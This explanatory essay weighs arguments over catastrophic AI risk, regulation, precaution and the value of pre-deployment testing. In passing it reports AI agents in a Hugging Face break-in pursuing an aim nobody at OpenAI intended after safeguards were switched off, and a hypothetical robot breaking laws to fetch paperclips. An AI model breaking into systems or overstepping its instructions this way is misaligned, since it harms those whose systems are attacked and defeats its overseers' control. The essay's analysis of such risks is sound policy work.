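### When the true risk may be zero

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course already determined whether it would hit, so the true chance was either 0% or 100%. The 2% reflected how imprecisely astronomers had measured that course, and further measurements settled the question. But when an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, no measurement can settle whether war will happen, because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet.

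Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. By this definition, an asteroid that might hit Earth is a speculative risk, but nuclear war isn't. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They use the term for a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system that works as designed but acts against what its developer or user intended. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with real power.

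The label doesn't cover ordinary accidents. Nobody doubts that faulty software can do damage quickly, so most of the argument about hasty deployment is unaffected. But the Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify, because the agents weren't broken in the way Knight Capital's program was, and they pursued an aim that nobody at OpenAI intended. OpenAI also reacted less firmly than the robot's imagined owners, since it made repairs and resumed testing after the early warnings. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, the break-in happened during testing, when they expect such behaviour to come to light.

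Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assumptions behind some disaster are true, and a 20% chance of the disaster if they are. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and someone who has to decide today should treat it like any other 2% risk. But research is unusually valuable here, because finding out whether the assumptions are true could move the risk to zero or to 20%. Waiting for the answer makes sense only if it will come before the danger does. Astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid YR4, whereas a company's next AI model may be in use within months.

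Alexander objects that the distinction makes no sense, because someone with perfect knowledge of the future would also give nuclear war a chance of either 0% or 100%. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead accepts the distinction but argues that AI belongs in the same category as nuclear war, because the danger from AI depends on billions of future choices about how to use it.

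Alexander also thinks the label encourages bad decisions. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated from the spread of Covid-19 and expected a pandemic. Others considered this too speculative because it assumed the virus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. Alexander argues that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. He admits that he picked a case where the worriers were right, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

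Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on speculative risks rather than ignore them, and to build defences that would work against many dangers at once. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor call those defences resilience. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who has powerful AI. Nonproliferation includes export controls on computer chips, licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

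They have two main objections to nonproliferation. First, it won't work for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Second, it creates a single point of failure. If everyone has to use models from two or three approved companies, one weakness affects everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A policy meant to improve safety would then worsen the common-mode problem.

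Thompson called Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay one of the wisest pieces on AI he had read. He finds its economic argument persuasive, but not its view of risk. He argues that AI is abnormal because it gains capabilities that even its developers didn't expect, including some useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks this could justify "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan describe and answer his conclusion in a 2026 sequel, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

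Thompson doesn't define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan offer three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect instead of harm that has happened.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

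The more of these three marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. A law requiring certification before an agent may control a water supply would have only the first, because a legislature could pass it in the usual way and it would bind the company whose own agent might do the harm. Making a company report or pay for an accident that its agent has already caused has none of the three. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore mostly about deliberate misuse, and it allows considerable regulation of companies that deploy their own systems carelessly.

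They begin their case against nonproliferation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, yet controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what the public can get. To widen that gap, a government would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on access to companies' own models, and perhaps eventually on where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

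Kapoor and Narayanan also recall earlier overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

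They acknowledge that a delay of a few months can still be valuable. If companies let the government evaluate models before release, defenders get time to prepare. Delay is even more useful against hasty deployment, because a company can test its own agent properly before deploying it, whatever anyone else does, whereas keeping a model away from every criminal requires worldwide controls.

Resilience has a good record in computer security. For years, programmers have used free tools to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and found many of the flaws first. Companies also pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan propose defending against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used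 AI. For a company like PocketOS, resilience would mean keeping a backup that the agent could not reach.

The approach has a serious problem with cost, though. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Someone still has to pay to protect the schools, hospitals and power grids that they describe as poorly defended. If those institutions or taxpayers pay, AI companies are passing on the cost of safety, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor blamed for the deadly races in older industries. A government could avoid this by making AI companies contribute, but resilience would then no longer have the advantage of costing them nothing.

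Resilience also depends on competent government. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and warnings have to reach thousands of local organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing these things well, and that this makes orders aimed at a few companies tempting. They would rather improve the normal process. That's a fair aim, but they are then comparing restrictions as governments would really carry them out with resilience as governments might one day manage it.

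### What 272 experts estimated

Some people try to settle the matter by asking specialists how likely a catastrophe is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

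The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks, and let people nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk and governance. Of the 826 people invited through the database or by colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

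Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and organisations would take no further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

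| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These are the five risks with the highest average severity. With no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, they put all 24 above 5%. Competition is the risk closest to hasty deployment, because its definition includes rushing out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. The experts expected pragmatic measures to more than halve that risk.

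These numbers are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to answer a long survey about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. They describe the results as a summary of what experts believe. The study's margins of error show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't capture any bias those experts share.

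The definition of catastrophe is a bigger problem. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as the same level of harm equates one death with a loss of $100,000. Two experts could give the same answer when one expected an expensive cyberattack and the other a deadly pandemic. The thresholds are also far above the dozens of deaths or $1 billion in losses that count as a catastrophe elsewhere in this discussion, so the estimates leave out most of the accidents that haste might cause.

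The separate estimates also don't give an overall risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If all the risks came from the same few events, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the estimate for the most likely single risk. The experts weren't asked which case was closer to the truth.

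Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such estimates in 2025. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. They argue that there is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a reliable model of them, so an estimate is only a personal judgment. The Delphi study doesn't overcome that objection, but it is better evidence of what specialists want governments to prioritize and of whom they hold responsible, which is both the developers of general-purpose AI and governments themselves.

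### What both sides accept

Rules don't have to wait for the two camps to agree on the odds. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides still disagree about the long term. The *AI 2027* authors think AI will probably match the best humans at almost everything within about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. But they all accept these measures:

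- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for believing their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate those systems regularly, during training as well as at the end.
- The law should better protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers should be able to test systems without legal risk.
- Governments should employ people with the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
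- Information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

The ban on AI controlling critical systems is the most directly relevant to hasty deployment, and it is a strong position for people who call AI a normal technology. Kapoor and colleagues list data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions as examples. They also advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and never giving one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. A water supply would surely count as critical, but other cases are less clear, such as an agent that can change software used by thousands of hospitals.

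Agreement between the two camps has not produced federal law in the United States. In their 2026 sequel, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

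## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Some critics think that arguing about the odds of catastrophe does harm in itself. They say it takes attention and money from people AI is already hurting, flatters AI companies by exaggerating what they have built, and leads to rules that suit large firms. Critics often make these charges of distraction, hype and regulatory capture together, but any of them could be true without the others. A warning can distract people even if it is accurate, and it can work as advertising even if it is sincere.

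### The 2023 statement and its authors since

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied three days later through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

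They accused the letter of distraction, writing that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell, who put this more bluntly: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." They also accused the letter of hype, objecting that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to trust chatbots too much and moves the blame from companies to machines. But they weren't against regulation. They supported the letter's proposal for watermarks on synthetic media, and they wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

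Gebru's position has hardened since then. In October 2026 she told Democracy Now! that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Goodman 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that she also told CNN that the focus on hypothetical autonomous machines and rivalry between countries pushes discrimination and opaque decisions into the background. Bender's recent complaint is about who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* cites her in arguing that journalists believe people in the industry too readily and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics.

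In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that framing the debate as a choice between AI apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The paper adds that the usual lists of immediate harms also neglect poorer countries.

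### An experiment with headlines

If talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, reading about extinction should make them worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments during 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

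Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they differed in content but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or the size of their impact.

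The table shows how much the existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate risks. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate risks | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
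| Second | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The 0.42-point fall is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so it was worth checking again, but the larger third experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

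This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and people can rate every risk as worrying, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which force a choice, in the first two experiments, but they used the ratings to test for distraction. Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", as the University of Zurich quotes her.

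Talk of extinction may not be a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They want more public pressure for AI regulation, and they think warnings of extinction have failed to produce it. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

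### News, laws and money

Institutions have less attention to spare than survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms harder to see. The review treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation as an open question, which can't be answered from the headline experiments.

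The charge is most plausible for news. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often raised existential themes. In September 2026, news organisations devoted a lot of space to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who said the industry was gambling with people's lives. But stories about extinction could displace stories on unrelated subjects, such as football, as easily as stories about present harms, such as biased hiring software. A proper test would count articles on present harms before and after each wave of warnings.

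Warnings of catastrophe have certainly reached the highest levels of government. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, mention a speech to the European Parliament that repeated a warning about extinction. Yet the EU's AI Act of 2024 counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, alongside harm to health and security. American politicians also worked on both present harms and catastrophic risks in the spring of 2026. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that senators introduced a bill on children's use of chatbots in the same week that news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model. However, the chatbot bill had large loopholes, and it is much easier to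 introduce a bill than to pass it.

Where governments have dropped protections against present harms, opposition to those protections may be a more direct explanation than distraction by talk of catastrophe. Officials who object to rules against bias can remove them without invoking a risk of extinction. In *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism*, Hendrix (2026) reports the legal scholar Spencer Overton's argument that the Trump administration's removal of safeguards against biased algorithms fits its broader efforts to advance ethnonationalism, and that the administration recast work on bias as an ideological threat to innovation.

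Funding is harder to judge. If a foundation gives $10 million to research on catastrophic risk, that takes money from research on biased hiring software only if the foundation would otherwise have paid for it, and a donor who cares only about extinction probably wouldn't have. Better evidence would be a funder with a fixed budget that moved money from one subject to the other. Critics also say that talk of existential risk has increased investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) urges caution about that claim and finds a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development then made people more worried. It accepts that such talk could be a distraction if it were only about imaginary future systems and played down current harms.

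Specialists don't seem to have forgotten present harms. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The last two resemble complaints in the 2023 statement. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that one worry about AI rarely crowds out another. Some remedies address both present harms and catastrophic risks. For example, an outside auditor with access to a company's records could look for discrimination as well as dangerous faults. But the auditor's time is limited, so someone has to decide what to check first.

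The claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms is therefore weak for public opinion but plausible for news coverage. It remains mostly untested for laws and budgets.

### Do warnings work as advertising?

Gebru says OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina*. In her view, politicians then write bad laws based on press releases because they don't ask mathematicians what the results mean.

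Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that frightening the public would be terrible marketing. Politicians have used researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI need fast growth to justify their valuations before selling shares to the public. The article says many people in the industry sincerely believe the warnings, although it considers figures such as a 10% chance of extinction guesswork. It also notes that speaking out can help a person's career.

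This makes a deliberate marketing plan less likely, but it doesn't refute the charge. The same warning could attract an investor seeking a share of an extremely powerful technology and alarm a senator who wants to restrict it. To test the charge, we would have to compare what investors and customers did after a warning with what they would have done without it, which is difficult when companies release new models and accidents happen in the same month.

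The point about blame is easier to check. Senator Josh Hawley, who has sponsored a bill on AI liability, complains that talk of the end of the world lets companies escape blame. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates this concern, which is also raised in the 2023 statement. A headline about rogue agents puts the blame on the machines, but OpenAI's staff had switched off safeguards and resumed testing after several warnings. Still, there was little doubt about OpenAI's responsibility once it had identified the agents as its own.

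The hype charge also has little force against the argument about hasty deployment, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. Neither Knight Capital's program nor Robodebt's was intelligent. Gebru's own phrase, "faulty, unreliable systems", describes well what could cause such an accident. The charge has more force against claims about the goals or abilities of future AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call catastrophic misalignment speculative.

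### Two opposite kinds of capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules it wants at the public's expense. Critics of AI companies use the term for two nearly opposite things.

Gebru means rules that are too weak. She says companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts won't hold them liable under existing law. Her example was the voluntary safety standards that the heads of several companies had signed at the White House two days earlier, on September 29.

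Critics on the right are more often concerned about rules that are too heavy for small competitors. *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published in the partisan newsletter Malone News, compares AI with American meatpacking. The largest packers supported federal inspection because it got their meat into European markets, and in 1906 they made sure that taxpayers would keep paying for it. Smaller packers then had to meet the same requirements. If every AI company had to pay $5 million for an audit, it would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but a company with $10 million would lose 50%.

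The two versions predict different lobbying, and companies have done some of each. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others reportedly warned him about it, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*. In the broadcast *Against the Doomers*, the conservative commentator Erickson argues that the regulation Anthropic and OpenAI want is aimed at Meta, whose open models compete with theirs. That would explain why Meta's head might resist rules that OpenAI welcomes, but so would an honest disagreement about the danger.

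Some existing laws don't fit well with the claim that regulating catastrophic risk serves to keep out competitors. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only frontier models, so they exempt nearly all small companies. A start-up would be subject to the rules only if it tried to build a model as large as those of the leading companies. Requiring every developer to have a licence would keep out competitors much more effectively.

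A company's support for a rule also doesn't show that the rule is bad. Large meatpackers may have wanted inspectors for selfish reasons, but the inspectors could still reject rotten meat. Comparing a bill before and after lobbying would be more informative, because it could show whether the companies removed the parts that would have cost them most. The charge of regulatory capture is still a good reason to look closely at what companies leave out of their proposals. Gebru and Erickson have little in common politically, but both say the companies are trying to avoid liability.

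### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the choice between present harms and future catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" risk. In the second type, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had suggested that ordinary AI could make existing dangers worse.

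Her illustration, set in 2040, describes a cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived. By then, fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The AI-driven attack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot as essential systems fail, and divisions caused by disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments busy with their own crises can't organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

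A smaller example shows how the weakening can go unnoticed. Suppose ten neighbouring towns let AI agents control the chlorine in their water. Each town starts with four engineers, the number it needs to run its plant by hand if the agent fails. To save money, each town lets one engineer go every year, knowing that it can borrow engineers from its neighbours.

| Engineers per town | Engineers in the region | Towns that can run by hand at once |
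|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 |

If the agents fail only one at a time, the neighbours help and nobody falls ill, so the record is as good in the last year as in the first. But a shared fault that stops three agents on the same day would now leave at least one town without safe water.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes financial crises similarly. Banks gradually held less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its trouble didn't lead to stricter rules. After years of this, one shock could bring down many banks. She concludes that a society can't rely on small accidents as warnings of this kind of risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that people who focus on identifiable incidents or vivid catastrophes can miss harm that builds up through everyday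 use. The paper says researchers should follow the effects of repeated AI use over time, without assuming that such use is harmful.

One objection is that Kasirzadeh stretches the term "existential risk". The philosopher Toby Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. Civilisations have also collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence for a permanent collapse because the world recovered.

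Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think "existential risk" has no single correct meaning, and that people should choose the definition most useful for their purpose. For law and policy, a useful definition keeps the distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) between catastrophes from which humanity can recover and those from which it can't. Kasirzadeh herself offers a weaker reading, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which avoids the problem and is much easier to believe, since financial crises have already built up this way.

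Even the weaker reading doesn't determine which present harms matter most. Kasirzadeh limits her account to critically significant harms and leaves others to work out the thresholds. A harm may also deserve a remedy without contributing to any collapse. The Australians who received unlawful Robodebt demands had a claim against their government whether or not the scheme made the country more fragile.

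To address fragility, Vredenburgh suggests learning from central banks, which now test whether banks could survive a sudden shock. The ten towns could run a similar test by switching off three of their agents on the same afternoon, with the water safely shut off, to see whether ten engineers could do the work of twelve.

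## When is it worth acting before harm occurs?

The ten towns could run their drill in an afternoon, so it needs little theory to justify it. Most precautions are more burdensome. If a government makes companies test their agents for months, or keeps agents out of certain jobs, people lose the good those agents would have done, perhaps to avoid an accident that would never have happened. Philosophers, lawyers and economists were working on this problem long before AI agents existed.

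### Collingridge's dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they know too little about its harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time people can see the harm, "control has become costly and slow".

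Collingridge's example was the car (Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Now the harm is obvious, but the changes are hard to make. Trying harder to predict these problems in 1908 might not have helped much. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, new technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people use them on a large scale.

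Collingridge thought change becomes expensive because technologies come to depend on each other. Imagine a hospital that lets an AI agent order its medicines. In the first month, the pharmacists could go back to the old ordering system over a weekend. Five years later, the hospital has closed its storeroom because the agent arranges daily deliveries, and its suppliers have stopped taking orders by phone. To remove the agent, the hospital would have to rebuild the storeroom and persuade the suppliers to take phone orders again.

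Collingridge's remedy for this was to make decisions that are easy to correct, because he didn't think better forecasting could solve it. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and soon put it right, and if the mistake does little damage in the meantime. According to Genus and Stirling, he preferred options with low fixed costs, and many small units to a few large ones. He criticised nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle because they took years to build and depended on specialised infrastructure, which made a mistaken decision very expensive to undo.

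AI agents do well by this standard at first, because a company can install one in a day and switch it off in a minute. They become hard to remove when users give up what they relied on before, such as the hospital's storeroom. Collingridge would therefore advise letting the hospital use the agent but requiring it to keep its storeroom.

Croy objects that this advice costs money and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend. An empty storeroom is worth keeping if the agent is likely to fail badly, but not if its mistakes will be rare and trivial. To decide, the hospital needs the kind of forecast that Collingridge considered impossible. Croy replies that people usually know something about a technology's likely effects. For example, people in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could predict the effects of cars. He suggests developing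 several versions of a technology and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

I find that Croy's objection damages the theory more than the advice.

Engineers have already learned a good deal about how automated systems fail from cases such as Knight Capital and CrowdStrike. A rough forecast of harm is enough to justify a cheap safeguard, though the forecast needs to be better if the safeguard is expensive.

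### Weak and strong precaution

Under a precautionary principle, governments act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The principle has many versions, and the difference between weak and strong ones is important.

The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator could rely on this to require the hospital's ordering software to cap doses, even if no agent had yet ordered a fatal amount.

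A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. It applies to any threat to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under this version, the hospital couldn't use the agent at all until the developer had shown it was safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts acting on a small risk, which he compares to buying insurance. But Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the hospital rejects the agent, tired pharmacists will go on making mistakes, and nobody can prove that this is safe either. Applied consistently, the strong principle would forbid both choices.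 Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains, and because they forget existing dangers when they focus on a new one.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who must produce evidence of safety. Firms that have to show their products are safe will research the risks, which is an advantage when the developer knows far more than the regulator. The rule doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and no developer can prove that an agent will never fail.

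Another reply is to keep strong precaution for the worst outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option pays either 7 or 6 and the other pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

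- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

An agent that sorts photographs fails the third condition, so its owner can ignore maximin. An agent that runs a power grid to save 1% on fuel probably meets all four conditions, so under Gardiner's rule the operator should not deploy it. The rule is harder to apply when caution could also end in disaster. If the agent's job is to detect attacks on the grid, leaving it out might cause a blackout, and maximin may not favour either choice. Gardiner's limits therefore answer Sunstein's objection only when the cautious option is reasonably safe.

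### What a month of testing is worth

When people are willing to put numbers on the risk, they can compare the cost of a delay with the harm it prevents. Suppose a developer could test a new agent for one more month. The delay would cost $100 million in lost benefits. If the agent has a certain serious flaw, the test has a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer can then repair it cheaply. If nobody finds the flaw, it will cause $50 billion of damage. With p as the probability that the flaw exists,

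expected saving = p × 0.5 × $50 billion.

If p is 1%, the test saves $250 million on average and is well worth its cost. If p is 0.2%, it saves only $50 million and isn't worth it. The test breaks even at 0.4%. Two people who agree about the cost of delay, the quality of the test and the size of the disaster can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one estimates p at 1% and the other at 0.2%.

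Experience is unlikely to settle which of them is right. If 300 earlier releases of similar agents had all been free of such a flaw, that would be fairly good evidence for a true rate of 0.2% rather than 1%, because such a record would have about a 55% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 5% chance at the higher one. But no developer has 300 comparable releases, and a new model may differ from the old ones in a way that changes the rate.

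A regulator who is unsure which of the two figures is right can still decide, because the expected saving depends on the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is. Anyone who gives the higher figure at least a 25% chance of being right should run the test. This doesn't help two people who are each confident in a different figure.

The same calculation limits how long a delay is justified. Each month of testing that doesn't reveal the flaw makes it less likely that the flaw exists, so another month of testing is worth less.

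| Month of testing | Chance of the flaw at the start | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | $250 million | $100 million |
| Second | 0.50% | $126 million | $100 million |
| Third | 0.25% | $63 million | $100 million |

Even someone who starts at 1% should release the agent after two months. In practice, testers would probably find fewer faults in the second month than in the first, since they tend to find the easy ones early. The case for a delay is therefore strongest when the developer can name a test that might change its decision, and weak when the developer would only be waiting.

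### What irreversibility adds

A decision that can't be undone gives us a further reason to wait, beyond any net benefit from the test.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand its power grid to AI agents and scrap the old controls. It expects a 90% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $50 billion, so going ahead now would gain it $4 billion on average. If it could instead wait a year and learn which outcome to expect, it would go ahead only in the good case. Waiting would reduce the gain in that case by $1 billion, to $9 billion, but the average gain would rise to 90% of $9 billion, or $8.1 billion. Waiting would therefore be better, even though going ahead now has a positive expected value.

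By keeping the old controls, the government could switch back quickly and lose only $1 billion if things go wrong. Starting at once would then be worth $8.9 billion on average, more than waiting. Keeping the controls is worth up to $0.8 billion in this example, though that figure depends on the guess of 10%. Croy wanted this kind of figure from Collingridge.

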